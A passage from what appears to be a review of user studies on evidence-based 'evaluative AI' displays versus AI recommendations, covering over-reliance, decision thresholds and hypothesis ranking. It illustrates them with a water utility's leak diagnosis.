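| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

Showing evidence for every price range gave the best Brier score, which measures how well people's confidence matched whether they were right. It also greatly reduced over-reliance, and the time people took did not differ significantly. But under-reliance, or rejecting the model's correct answers, rose from 17.8 to 24.4 percent. The balance was favourable partly because the model was wrong so often. If people behaved the same way with a model that was right more than about 76 percent of the time, the additional correct answers they rejected would outnumber the wrong ones they avoided.

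The evidence can also mislead people. In a follow-up with 95 people who wrote down their reasons, the evidence for one house pointed strongly to a medium price. Everyone chose "medium", but the house belonged in the high range. All the evidence came from a single model, so people could not discover its error by comparing hypotheses. An ensemble could supply evidence from separate models, though Le and colleagues did not test that.

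### How much evidence people require

Two displays can lead people to make different mistakes even when accuracy is equal. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people word puzzles in which they decided whether a theme was present among 16 words. The AI's answers were right 70 percent of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly among people who received recommendations, people who explored evidence without a recommendation, and people who had no AI help.

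To compare the groups' errors, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell two situations apart, $d'$, from the threshold for saying "yes", $c$:

$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(Z(H)+Z(F)\big)$$

$H$ is the share of real themes that a person accepts, $F$ is the share of false ones, and $Z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve. People who saw a recommendation with an explanation had a threshold 0.34 lower than people who had no AI help. People who explored evidence without a recommendation did not differ significantly in threshold from those who had no AI help.

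Suppose, for example, that an operator recognises 60 percent of leaks and wrongly diagnoses a leak in 10 percent of other anomalies. Lowering the threshold by 0.34, with no change in $d'$, would raise these figures to about 72 and 17 percent. The utility would miss fewer leaks but dig more holes where there is no leak. That might be a good trade, but the utility should choose it deliberately rather than let it result from the design of a screen.

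### Ranking hypotheses by argument

Miller's proposal does not specify how to combine many pieces of evidence. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose treating hypotheses and evidence as arguments in a network. Each argument has an initial weight between 0 and 1, and each link has its own weight and shows whether one argument supports or attacks another. An algorithm then calculates the final strength of every argument and ranks the hypotheses.

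Evidence in this network can also attack other evidence. In the town, a maintenance note saying that the inlet flow meter had jammed would weaken the flow reading, and therefore every hypothesis that the reading supported, without counting directly against a leak. The operator could also contest the ranking by changing a weight or adding a missing argument, such as "a contractor worked on this main yesterday".

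Yin and colleagues list properties a good ranking should have. For example, adding evidence for a hypothesis should never lower its rank, and a small change in the weights should not overturn the order. They report that existing methods satisfy the first, but that it is unclear whether they satisfy the second. They also suggest merging networks from several agents, which would suit an ensemble, although an error shared by several models would still look like independent support.

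The proposal is a position paper without a user study. A ranking might also bring back the problem Miller wanted to avoid, because a tired operator may treat the top hypothesis as a recommendation.

### Do people look at the evidence?

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), compares highlighted words, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning as ways to explain a model's output. Sun argues that no single form is enough for every task, and that a readable explanation can still misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

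The thesis includes *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), a user study in which 208 crowdworkers each checked eight claims with an AI system's help and decided whether to use its verdict or do more research. One group read explanations of the verdict, another read explanations of why the system was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents the system had based its verdict on.

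Participants rated these documents as the most useful source of information, whether or not the system was right and whichever explanation they had. People with a written explanation used the documents less, but turned to them when the explanation seemed weak. Those who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations, and those who trusted it less tended to use the documents.

Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, from one model, so Warren and colleagues did not test how people choose between rival explanations. But their result suggests that each hypothesis on the town's screen should link to the raw pressure and flow readings. Without that link, a fluent sentence about a leak might discourage the operator from checking the readings.

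### Time, workload and the number of hypotheses

Exploring evidence can be slow. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people averaged 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored evidence without a recommendation and 28.9 seconds when they received only a recommendation. The house-price experiment found no such difference, perhaps because its participants had only six features to consider. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that weighing evidence takes more effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

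acknowledges that weighing evidence takes more effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

People do not always use what they say they want. When Miller described the two approaches to an audience of more than 100, only three people preferred the adviser who gives an answer and defends it. But in experiments Miller cites, participants least liked the designs that most reduced over-reliance. Miller recommends the hypothesis-driven approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, when the person has time to explore. That would suit a possible leak that can wait half an hour, but an operator dealing with a burst main that is flooding a street may need one recommended action.

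None of these experiments establishes how many hypotheses to show. Tsuchiya and Baba varied the number of advisers, but their tasks had only two possible answers, so even five advisers could support at most two hypotheses. Participants also read the explanations one after another. Those with five advisers had 250 to read in a single session, and fatigue could have hidden a benefit of having more advisers. Le and colleagues always showed three hypotheses, and Miller's three highlighted diagnoses are only an illustration.

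A reasonable design for the town would group the models by hypothesis. If five models supported two causes, the screen would show two entries, each with the strongest evidence for and against that cause and the next check to make. The effect of a single dissenter is another reason to keep minority hypotheses visible. The screen could also state how often the models had been wrong together in the past, although none of these studies tested whether such a warning works.

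### What trained operators might do differently

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public doing short tasks for small payments. A water operator knows the network, can order another measurement and will usually learn what the crew found. Miller cites research in which some reasoning biases became less common when people could practise, gather information and receive feedback. Operators might therefore resist a unanimous wrong answer better than the crowdworkers did.

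People might also rely on AI advice too little. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists who made their own judgement first were less likely to use AI advice, even when the AI was more accurate. For such users, a display that encourages more scepticism could do harm. Experts may also disagree about what a good explanation is, as the two Volvo engineers did in their ratings.

Benk and Miller found that people who knew more about the task were better at telling true themes from false ones, but recommendations shifted their thresholds just as much as other people's. They conclude that expertise does not protect against this shift. Their participants were members of the public with varying knowledge of word puzzles, so the finding is a reason to test trained operators but cannot replace that test.

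*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) provides a suitable study design. Its 35 participants made decisions about 12 simulated medical emergencies while a voice-over supplied new information. They had no AI support in some cases, AI-generated information in others, and both AI-generated information and recommendations in the rest. Some of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. A utility could replay past anomalies to its operators in the same way, under realistic time limits, including several nights when every model gave the same wrong explanation.
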